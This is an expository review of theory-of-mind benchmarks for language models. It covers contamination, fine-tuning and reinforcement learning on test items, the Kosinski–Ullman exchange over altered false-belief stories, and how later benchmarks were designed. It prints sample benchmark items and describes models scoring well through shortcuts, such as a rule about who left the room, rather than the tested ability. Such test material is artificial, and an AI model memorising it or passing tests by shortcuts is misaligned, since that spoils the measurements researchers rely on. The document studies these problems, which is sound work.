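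The rate is natural only for MBPP, though. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data or in their pre-training sample, so its natural rate appears to be about zero. Replacing 500 examples also made one training example in twenty a murder mystery. The experiment shows what would happen if a story benchmark leaked as heavily as a set of beginners' programming exercises. The Sally-Anne story, which psychologists and textbooks have retold for forty years, may well have leaked that heavily, but a benchmark from last year probably hasn't.

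### The same experiment with theory-of-mind items

Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained models on most of the items in four theory-of-mind benchmarks and tested them on the rest. Two of the benchmarks were ToMi and its successor Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs up to four deep, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Language models wrote the stories in the other two, BigToM and OpenToM.

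Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 55.3% to 75.1% on unseen ToMi items, and from 46.5% to 82.5% on unseen OpenToM items. These gains roughly match or exceed those on the murder mysteries.

Reinforcement learning raised them further, to 82.9% and 90.5%. Oh and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average of eight answers to the same question. An answer earned 2 points if it was right and lost 2 if it was wrong. It also earned half a point if it followed the required format and lost half a point if it didn't. If two of eight well-formatted answers are right, they score 2.5 each, the other six score −1.5 each, and the average is −0.5. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the two right answers and more weakly away from the rest.

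Oh and colleagues suspected that models can often identify what a character believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what the character will do. The format they required therefore included an if-then rule, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte". Asking for a rule, without any training, raised the average score across five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 45.5% to 52.4%. Reinforcement learning with rules raised it to 74.2%. The scoring program didn't check whether the rule was true or whether the model had used it. Oh and colleagues warn that the gains may come from the short, structured format and may not extend to more natural settings. Because the held-out items came from the same four benchmarks, the results don't show whether the models learned theory of mind or only how to answer those benchmarks.

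### ExploreToM: stories made to be hard

Training on one source of stories and testing on another is a better experiment. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a generator that produces both test items and training data.

A language model proposes a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and containers. A program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (for example, by salting an apple), or tell each other things in private or in public. After every action, hand-written rules update the facts, what each character knows, and what each knows about the others. A character can also be too distracted to notice an action, or can watch in secret, so Diane may see Beth salt the apple without Beth knowing. The program takes the correct answers from this record without using a language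 model. A person answered 100 of the questions, and 99 of the answers matched the program's.

Most plots made this way are easy, so the program searches for hard ones with a standard algorithm called A*. It gives each unfinished plot *s* a cost,

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

and extends plots with a low cost first. Here g(s) is the share of questions about the plot that the target model answers correctly. The other term, h(s), estimates how hard it will be to finish the plot as the user wants it, for instance with three people and four important actions. To compute it, the program tries 50 random continuations and multiplies the share that don't fit by 0.1. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about one plot correctly and 20 of the 50 continuations don't fit. The cost is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.44. A plot on which the model gets 70% right costs at least 0.70, so the program works on the first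 one. A language model can then turn the finished plot into natural prose.

Sclar and colleagues report accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. These are each model's worst results across 18 sets of actions, on plots selected because that model had failed on them. Each model was also tested on a random sample of items from the stories built to be hard for it, including question types that the search had not targeted. On these, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 57%.

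Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 generated stories with questions and answers raised its ToMi score from 68% to 95%, the 27-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. Its score also rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, from 75% to 81% on BigToM, and from 0.39 to 0.46 on OpenToM, which uses a different scale. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, its score stayed near zero.

The gain on ToMi may not be real transfer, even though none of the training stories came from ToMi. ToMi's plots use only three kinds of action (entering, leaving and moving an object), all of which are in ExploreToM's list, and Sclar and colleagues describe their stories as a conceptual superset of earlier work. Spiesberger and colleagues count more general problems with the same solution as semantic duplicates, so many of the 79,700 stories would probably count as duplicates of ToMi items. The gains were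 also smaller on BigToM and OpenToM, which are less like the training data. The FANToM result is weak evidence either way, because FANToM items can be more than 1,000 tokens long and the model had trained on at most 300 at a time.

In a further experiment, the ToMi score depended heavily on how many of the training stories required the model to track differing beliefs. At least 78% of the plots that Sclar and colleagues generated at random did not require this, because everyone in the story ended up believing the same things. They suspect that much ordinary text, such as news, rarely requires it either. If so, a few thousand false-belief items could teach a model something rare in the rest of its training data, whether an ability or just the pattern of the test.

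### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (April 2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning greatly raises language models' scores on these tests. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 items from Hi-ToM's generator, with beliefs nested at most three deep, and 1,200 items from ExploreToM. The standard 7B model's score rose from 28.8% to 82.8% on questions with four levels of belief, which it had never trained on, and from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi.

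Two other results made Lu and colleagues doubt that this was theory of mind. Fine-tuning on the answers alone, without any reasoning, did even better, with 94.0% on the four-level questions and 80.9% on ToMi. The smaller models also improved while they stopped reasoning, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter as its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled to 79.2%. But a version of the 7B model made for long texts kept writing out who had seen what. When the researchers removed the concluding sentence from its reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score on the four-level questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

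In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, with 900 items from each, and used OpenToM only for testing. Scores on the training benchmarks rose sharply, for example from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when asked to reason step by step.

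The gain disappeared when the question format changed. The model that scored 91.5% was trained on FANToM questions with two possible answers. When Sarangi and Salam tested it on FANToM questions that ask for a list of the characters who know a certain fact, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

In Sarangi and Salam's Hi-ToM tests, the untrained model got 65.8% of the one-level questions right and 34.2% of the four-level ones. After training on questions with one to three levels, it scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those levels, and 94.2% on the four-level questions, which it was not trained on. A model that worked through each character's beliefs should not score higher on four levels than on one. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting some regularity in the stories, though they did not identify it.

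*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for answering Hi-ToM questions. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost character in the chain of beliefs left the scene, regardless of what the other characters saw. This rule alone gets 95% of the benchmark right and 99% of the three- and four-level questions, which explains why the hardest questions became the easiest. It also makes the high four-level scores that Lu and colleagues reported less impressive.

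Zhong and colleagues had looked for such shortcuts in eight benchmarks. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, turned each rule into a program, and counted the rule as a shortcut if its program beat guessing by at least 20 points. They also measured whether surface features, such as the length of an option, gave away the answer. Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed, while OpenToM and three others passed.

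They then repeated the training experiment with both kinds of data. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that benchmark from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its Hi-ToM score. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM gave smaller but real gains on other benchmarks. They think Lu and colleagues found plain fine-tuning superior largely because the benchmarks in that study had shortcuts.

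The table collects the results from tests on benchmarks that the models had not trained on. All are percentages.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | ExploreToM (fine-tuning) | ToMi | 68 | 95 |
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | ExploreToM (fine-tuning) | Hi-ToM | 30 | 59 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM (reinforcement learning) | ToMi | 54.7 | 74.0 |
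| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM (reinforcement learning) | OpenToM | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | ExploreToM (reinforcement learning) | Hi-ToM | 44.4 | 37.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ExploreToM (reinforcement learning) | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenToM (reinforcement learning) | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 |
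| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenToM (reinforcement learning) | ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 |

Lu and colleagues' positive result and Sarangi and Salam's null result can both be right, because much of the disagreement comes from using different tests. The positive result is from ToMi, Hi-ToM's direct predecessor, and the null result is from OpenToM, which has different stories and questions.

Studies disagree about how training on ExploreToM affects Hi-ToM scores, which rose by 29 points in one study and fell by 7 or 8 in two others. The study that found a gain used a different model and far more training data, with a wider range of plots, but nobody has tested which of these differences explains the result. Scores before training also vary between studies. Oh and colleagues measured 27.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM, while Lu and colleagues, who used other prompts and a different selection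 of questions, measured 52.2%. Since the starting score can vary by 24 points, part of a gain may come just from learning to answer in the expected form.

### How far a gain has to carry

A gain starts to look like an ability when it appears on a test with different stories and a different form of question, on which the untrained model does better than guessing and no known shortcut works. Better scores on unseen items of the same benchmark are not enough, because a single rule about who left the room can produce them. Better scores on a second benchmark with the same kind of plot add little. Only the last row of the table, ToMATO, clearly meets the standard. ToMATO uses conversations instead of stories and passed the audit. Training that raised the OpenToM score by 43 points raised the ToMATO score by 2.9.

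The gain should also hold when the story is changed so that the old answer is wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested this by changing a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. The model trained on OpenToM with reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. The one trained with plain fine-tuning fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, so it had relied more on the stories' surface features.

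A model may have learned something general even if its gain doesn't carry over to a second test, because that test may also require other skills, such as reading a long conversation or producing a list. The largest model any of these groups trained had 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might learn more from the same items. Spiesberger and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own project, which is that shallow generalisation may be good enough in practice if developers can train models on nearly every task people care about. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the score would still not be a valid measure of theory of mind.

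Researchers built generators such as ExploreToM partly so that tests would not run out, but anyone who can generate new test items can also generate training items. Sclar and colleagues published both the ExploreToM program and a dataset made with it. Within four months, Lu and colleagues had used 1,200 items from that dataset for training. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 60.5% to 93.3% on ExploreToM questions. GPT-4o, a far larger model without that training, scored 67.4%.

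## The false-belief tests of 2023, their altered versions and later models

Outside researchers can rarely train a company's model with and without a set of test items. They usually have only the model's answers and some dates: when the items were published, when the model's training data ended and when a model first passed. The exchange that followed Kosinski's February 2023 preprint is a good case because most of the dates are known. Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist and one of Hu's co-authors, replied that same month with altered stories that the best model in the preprint failed. Researchers have given stories like his to newer models ever since.

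### Forty new tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, assumed that the classic stories were in the models' training data, so he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new ones. The assistant wrote 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks in August 2021. According to Kosinski, the training data of all the models he tested ended before September 2021. That data is therefore very unlikely to have included these stories, though it surely included others like them.

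The models completed sentences instead of answering questions. In one unfinished sentence from the task about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", Sam, who has found the bag, opens it. This tests whether the model can identify the contents. In another, she phones a friend to say what she has found, which tests whether the model can infer what she believes. In 1,000 attempts at each sentence, GPT-4 always completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate".

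A model that assumes everyone in such stories is mistaken would get this right too. Kosinski's reviewers pressed him on such weaknesses, and the final version, published in 2024, adds three controls in which Sam's belief is true. In these, she looks into the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is inside. In the controls for the transfer tasks, the owner watches the move, or hears about it by phone, or the other person puts the object back where it was. In each task, the false-belief story and its three controls also have reversed versions, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped, for example. That makes eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to solve the task.

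### How much the scoring rule changed

Under this rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo and an older OpenAI model, davinci-003, each solved 20%. In the preprint, davinci-003 had solved 90%.

About 30 points of that 70-point fall came from rewriting the stories. The original story about a cat, for example, ended by stating that the cat's owner did not know what had happened in the room while he was away, which is a strong hint. The final version leaves that sentence out. Davinci-003 still solved 60% of the revised stories when the controls were not counted. Counting them lowered its score by the other 40 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo also fell from 60% to 20% at this step.

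It is tempting to conclude that the older models had been assuming a false belief all along. But a model that did this every time would fail every control and score zero. A simple calculation also shows how severe the rule is. Suppose a model gets a false-belief story and its reversed version right in 60% of tasks, finds the three pairs of controls just as hard, and makes its errors at random. It will get all four pairs right in only

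0.6⁴ = 0.13,

or 13% of tasks. The measured 20% is a little better than that. Real errors aren't random in this way, so the calculation doesn't show that the controls were no harder than the false-belief stories. It does show that most of the 40-point drop could come from asking for four times as many correct answers. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 93% on each pair.

The rule also makes Kosinski's comparisons with children hard to use. By Ullman's account, the preprint put the best model level with nine-year-olds. The final version puts the same model below the average three-year-old. The children's averages come from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and those children did not have to get 16 answers right to pass.

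GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% on the original stories to 75%, though the first figure is for the March 2023 version and the second for the June version. Kosinski takes the score as evidence against recall, since a remembered answer would have to be adapted to fit each control. That rules out a fixed answer but not a learned rule. A model that always named the place where the owner last saw the cat, or was last told it was, would get all eight cat scenarios right. However, GPT-4 did worse on these transfer tasks (60% solved) than on the contents tasks (90%).

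### Ullman's eight alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of the preprint's stories in four ways each. He tested davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word.

In the unaltered popcorn story, Sam cannot see into the bag. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. A second prompt tested the same belief indirectly by saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and leaving the model to complete what she loves eating. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. "Chocolate" is the right answer to both prompts, because Sam has only the label to go by.

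Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that its contents are visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can now see the popcorn, so "popcorn" should complete both sentences. For the first, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. For the second, it was right, giving "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

Ullman originally reported that both went wrong. He later traced this to a stray double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely word in the second sentence. This correction is nearly as informative as the result, because an extra space wouldn't change a person's opinion about what Sam likes to eat.

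The table gives the percentage probability of the wrong answer for each of the eight alterations. The first sentence states what the character believes or thinks, and the second is about what Sam loves eating or where someone will look for the cat.

| Change to the story | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn | 97 | 81 |
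| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 63 |
| The cat moves between transparent containers | 94 | 90 |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97 | 74 |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The sentences are about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

The model preferred the wrong answer 15 times out of 16. Some items are weaker than others, though. If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to think that the bag contains either chocolate or popcorn. The last alteration is the most damaging. It adds no new physical facts, and Mark, who put the cat in the box himself, should obviously look for it there. Ullman suggests that a model would make this mistake if it had learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look where the object isn't.

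### Do a few failures outweigh many successes?

Kosinski had 40 tasks and Ullman had two, but Ullman argues that counting is the wrong way to decide. Suppose a machine that is claimed to have learned multiplication answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average these results and call it 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned a method that works for any two numbers.

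Kosinski replies that a few white swans don't prove that there are no black ones, and that two hand-picked tasks can't show how often a model fails. That is true, but Ullman wanted to know whether the successes came from a method that would still work if the story changed, not how often models fail. Kosinski's better reply is that a failure can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, as when poor children miss an item in an intelligence test because they don't know what a regatta is. Similarly, a model that fails on the transparent bag may not understand transparency. The multiplication example doesn't show this problem, because computing a large product requires only multiplication. The example also works only if anyone who has the method uses it without mistakes, and many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

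Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make a related objection in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They say that concluding from such failures that a model has no theory of mind is valid only if theory of mind is all or nothing, and that in people it varies by degree. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Ullman's narrower point about davinci-003, which did fail most of the 40 tasks when Kosinski added controls to all of them.

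### The alterations at scale

Ullman did not test GPT-4. Natalie Shapira and colleagues did in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), where they applied his changes systematically to Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% of the items with transparent containers right. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the models tended to follow the label rather than answer at random. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models' earlier successes depended on shallow rules of thumb.

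Some of their stories may have encouraged the mistake. Hu and colleagues point to one about a hard drive that contains audio files but, "confusingly", is labelled "video files". A child watching puppets can ignore the label, but readers tend to assume that a detail in a written story is there for a reason. When they learn that Sam reads the label, they may suppose that it affects what she thinks.

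James Strachan, Cristina Becchio and colleagues compared models with people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). They used published tests of false belief, irony, hints, social blunders and characters' motives, and wrote new items for comparison. GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on most of the tests, including false belief, and also did well on the new items.

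One of the journal's referees pointed out that this comparison is weaker than it looks, because every new false-belief story still followed the familiar plot, in which one character puts something away and leaves, another moves it, and the first comes back. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the new items deliberately kept the logic and structure of the old ones and changed only the details. Similar scores on old and new items are therefore evidence against the models having memorised the wording, but the models could still have learned the plot.

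The referee offered a different story. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with concert tickets in the side pocket. While Anna is in the bathroom, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. After Anna returns, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4's answer was that Anna would look in the side pocket, where she had first put them. One answer to one story proves little, and the referee guessed that developmental psychologists who skimmed the story would make the same mistake. Strachan and colleagues then added altered stories, which they called perturbations to distinguish them from the new items.

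Hu and colleagues also gave the altered stories to people, and report that they did worse on these than on the ordinary ones, although the models did worse still. So the alterations are not as trivial as Ullman called them in his title. If adults sometimes fail the altered stories, a failure can't by itself show that a model has no theory of mind, though the gap between people and models still needs an explanation.

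### Where GPT-4 went wrong

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) looked for the step at which the models fail. Pi and colleagues took 14 of Shapira's stories about transparent containers and added a few words at a time, with each addition spelling out one inference that a reader would normally make. If the added words raised the score, the model had probably not been making that inference unaided. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They ran each version of each story 20 times on each model. These are the percentages of right answers.

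| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27.1 |
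| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 55.7 |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion that a model might not understand the word probably doesn't explain these failures. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat. Adding that she recognises its contents brought GPT-4 close to 90%, about the score Kosinski had reported for it on unaltered contents tasks. The order of looking and reading mattered little. Pi and colleagues ran the last two versions only on GPT-4, because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

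A simple rule such as "repeat the label" does not easily explain these results. GPT-4 scored 62 points higher on stories in which Anna recognises the contents than on nearly identical stories in which she recognises the label, so it was using information about what she knows. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack common-sense links between looking at a thing and recognising it.

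Whether that counts as a defence of GPT-4 depends on what theory of mind includes. Working out what someone knows from what she can see is a large part of what these tests are meant to measure, and Ullman chose the transparent bag because young children already understand it. The sentence that led GPT-4 to answer correctly states that Anna knows what is in the container, which is the inference the alteration was meant to test. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to language models never having seen a transparent bag. If that were the cause, some improvement would be expected when the story says that anyone can see inside, but there was none.

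### Newly written alterations for reasoning models

In January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* how several reasoning models did on alterations like Ullman's. Because Ullman's paper is free to read and newer models may have trained on it, the three researchers wrote a new story for each of his eight principles. The transparent bag became a see-through cardboard box that contains toys but is labeled "nike shoes", and the cat became a flower.

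They tested Anthropic's Claude with and without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A model earned full marks if its answer and explanation were both right, and half marks if its explanation came close or it corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the average score for the two questions about each story, out of a maximum of 1. The paper gives no scores for the eighth principle, the question about the character who moved the object.

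| Alteration | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
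| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reasoning models did far better than davinci-003 on five of the seven alterations, but nearly all of them scored zero on the other two. De Haan and colleagues think these two are harder because a person solves them by picturing the room, which a language model can't do. Claude's working suggests another cause. In the story about a flower on a chest, Claude wrote that the owner had not seen the move, identified the story as a "classic false belief task" and answered it as one.

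The stories may also be at fault. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he comes back. In the new version, the owner of the flower only enters the room, and the story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A sensible reader could reply that he will first look for the flower on the chest, where he left it. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so there is no way to tell whether the zeros come from the models' mistakes or from flaws in the test. The two stories about transparent things differ in a similar way. The one the models passed states that you can see what is inside the box, while the one most of them failed leaves the reader to infer this.

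De Haan and colleagues attribute the higher scores to robustness. They think the models could already solve such problems in 2023, but odd wording easily misled them, and training in reasoning has made them more reliable. The best support for this is that Claude averaged 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without it on the five alterations that at least one model passed fully. That is a difference of three points over ten questions, so it is suggestive at most.

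They also reproduce another group's results, which partly point the other way. That group used a reworded version of ToMi, split into stories where the character's belief is false and stories where it is true, as it is in most of Ullman's alterations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% and 36%. With more reasoning effort, the false-belief score of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. A model that always expected people to be mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and zero on true ones. On this benchmark, reasoning sometimes moved models towards that error, which Kosinski added his controls to catch, though o1 got slightly better at true beliefs with more effort.

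### Did training on the alterations produce the later successes?

Ullman declined to publish a program for generating alterations, because a model trained on its output could pass the tests without anyone knowing what it had learned. In a footnote, he added that his own examples had probably made later researchers' work harder, and apologised. He and Hu and colleagues later used the term "training away" for the problem of updating a model on items it has failed. They compare this to a machine that multiplies by looking up products in a table. Each time it gets one wrong, someone adds the right answer to the table. Its score rises as people keep testing it, but it never learns to multiply.

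Their definition is narrower than contamination in general. It covers only apparent progress within a single closed model, which a company can change after release without saying so. Writing new items helps only temporarily, because each one can be added to the table after its first use. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing fixed, openly available models. One of Strachan's referees had similarly asked for an open model, because nobody could repeat the tests exactly on a version of ChatGPT that kept changing.

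To show that a later model succeeds because it was trained on the published items, one would need to know that an update used those items and that the model still fails similar items it hasn't trained on. The dates help with the first point.

| Stories | Public since | Models | Training data ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original tasks | February 2023 | davinci-003, GPT-4 | Before September 2021 | 90% and 95% solved |
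| Ullman's alterations | February 2023 | davinci-003 | Before September 2021 | Wrong on 15 of 16 sentences |
| Shapira's transparent containers | 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Before September 2021 | About 20% right |
| De Haan's new alterations | January 2026 | Claude, GPT-5, R1, Grok-3-mini | Not given | High on five of seven |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out four months after Ullman's paper and still got about four in five of the transparent-container items wrong. In October 2023, the referee who wrote the concert-ticket story reported that GPT-4 also failed an item with a see-through purse. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the published failures that year, the training didn't fix them.

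GPT-4 did handle a story much like one of Ullman's that davinci-003 had failed. In Ullman's story, a trusted friend speaks to Sam before she reads the label. In Kosinski's control, her cousin phones after she has read it and tells her to ignore it, and GPT-4 correctly completed the sentence about her belief 99.6% of the time. According to Kosinski, both models' training data predates September 2021, so neither should have been trained on Ullman's paper, although that cut-off may not cover everything used in post-training. The natural explanation seems to be that GPT-4 is a better model, but Kosinski's version may simply have been easier because the deciding fact came at the end, since Ullman had noticed that davinci-003 was strongly affected by whether the label came last.

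The published alterations were available early enough to be in the 2025 models' training data, and de Haan and colleagues give no cut-off dates that would exclude this. Memorised answers can't explain the models' scores, because the stories were new. An unannounced update can't explain the scores of DeepSeek R1, whose parameters are public and which did about as well as GPT-5 on the five easier alterations. But R1 might have trained on Ullman's paper, or on discussions of it, before its release. A model could learn from his examples that a transparent bag or a trusted friend reverses the usual answer, and then apply this to a new story about a box of toys. The results fit this kind of shallow generalisation as well as they fit better reasoning.

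Two details count somewhat against exposure as the explanation. Ullman published all eight alterations together, so a model that had learned them from his paper should also have improved on the versions with transparent containers and with "on" instead of "in". If the new versions of those two stories are ambiguous, however, the low scores don't show that the models had failed to learn them. Comparing Claude with and without reasoning gives clearer evidence, because switching reasoning off doesn't change what the model was trained on. Exposure alone therefore can't explain the difference between 0.70 and 1.00, although reasoning might help a model use something it had read.

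De Haan and colleagues replaced Ullman's stories instead of giving the models both sets, which would have allowed a simple comparison. If a model did much better on Ullman's published stories than on equally difficult new ones, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much it had gained from their publication.

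## Successive theory-of-mind benchmarks and how fast scores rose

Ullman's altered stories show where a model goes wrong, but there are too few of them to rank dozens of models. Computer scientists have built benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of items to do that. Eight of these, published between 2019 and January 2026, are enough to show how quickly scores rose. There are many others. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists PersuasiveToM, which uses persuasive dialogues, and UniToMBench, which builds on ToMBench. If models passed these tests mainly by training on published copies, today's models should score highest on the oldest benchmarks, which is true of some old benchmarks but clearly not of others.

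### What each benchmark changed

ToMi (2019) was designed to fix an earlier collection of stories built from Sally-Anne templates. According to *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025), those stories were so formulaic that they gave misleading results, especially for systems trained on some of them. ToMi added irrelevant sentences and varied the order of events, but it kept the templates, and other researchers later found similar flaws in it.

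Three more benchmarks followed in 2023. Hi-ToM kept the templates and added nested beliefs, characters who deceive each other and a choice of 15 answers, so guessing is right only about 7% of the time. BigToM uses causal templates in which what a person sees affects what she believes, and her beliefs and desires affect what she does. Language models wrote stories to fit these templates. Hu and colleagues praise BigToM for testing the steps of the reasoning and not just one famous plot, because the same story can appear with or without the crucial observation.

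*FANToM* (2023) notes that many earlier benchmarks tested false beliefs with narratives. It instead uses conversations between several people. One person leaves, the others keep talking, and that person returns without knowing what they said.

OpenToM (2024) went back to stories but gave the characters personalities and preferences, and some of its questions are about their feelings. Chen and colleagues built ToMBench, also from 2024, to avoid leaked items and to test more than false belief. It covers eight kinds of psychological test, including ones on hints and social blunders. Posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo inspired many of its stories.

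Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) objected in *SimpleToM* that words like "sees" and "thinks" reveal to a model what a story is testing. They used two-sentence stories without such words, and asked what a character would do as well as what she knew. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers accepted on every point.

In *CogToM* (January 2026), the newest of the eight, Tong, Yue and colleagues argue that most earlier benchmarks focused mainly on false belief. Their benchmark has 46 types of task and 8,513 items in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items from examples, and 42 graduate students answered them independently to check the answer key. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models tested, so it was tested partly on items it had written.

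### Two items worked through

This short story follows Hi-ToM's pattern:

> Ada, Ben and Cleo are in the kitchen. Ada puts the tangerine in the drawer and leaves. Ben moves it to the fridge and leaves. Cleo moves it to a bag.

Ada thinks Ben thinks the tangerine is in the drawer, because she knows he watched her put it there and she doesn't know what happened after she left. Ben also thinks Ada thinks it is in the drawer. He last saw it in the fridge, but he knows she had already gone by then. A solver who reports Ben's own belief instead will wrongly say the fridge. Each extra level of belief adds another person whose comings and goings the solver has to compare with everyone else's.

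Zhong and colleagues' shortcut chooses an answer based on when the first person named in the question left. It correctly answers "the drawer" to the question that starts with Ada, but incorrectly answers "the fridge" to the one that starts with Ben. The shortcut works for nearly all of Hi-ToM's three- and four-level questions, so most of them must resemble the question about Ada, and their nesting makes the benchmark harder only for a solver who works through it.

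SimpleToM makes a much shorter story difficult in another way. In Gu and colleagues' example, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. She isn't aware of the mould because the can is closed and opaque, although the story doesn't mention either fact. She will therefore pay, which is reasonable given what she knew.

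All three answers follow from the same fact about Mary, but models often get only the first one right. Claude-3-Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got 87.2% of the awareness questions right, 23.6% of the behaviour questions and 16.7% of the judgement questions. Each question has two answers, so guessing would get about half right. The model usually answered correctly that Mary did not know about the mould, but then predicted that she would act as if she did. GPT-3.5 got only 7.6% of the behaviour questions right. Three-year-olds make the same kind of error when they insist that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

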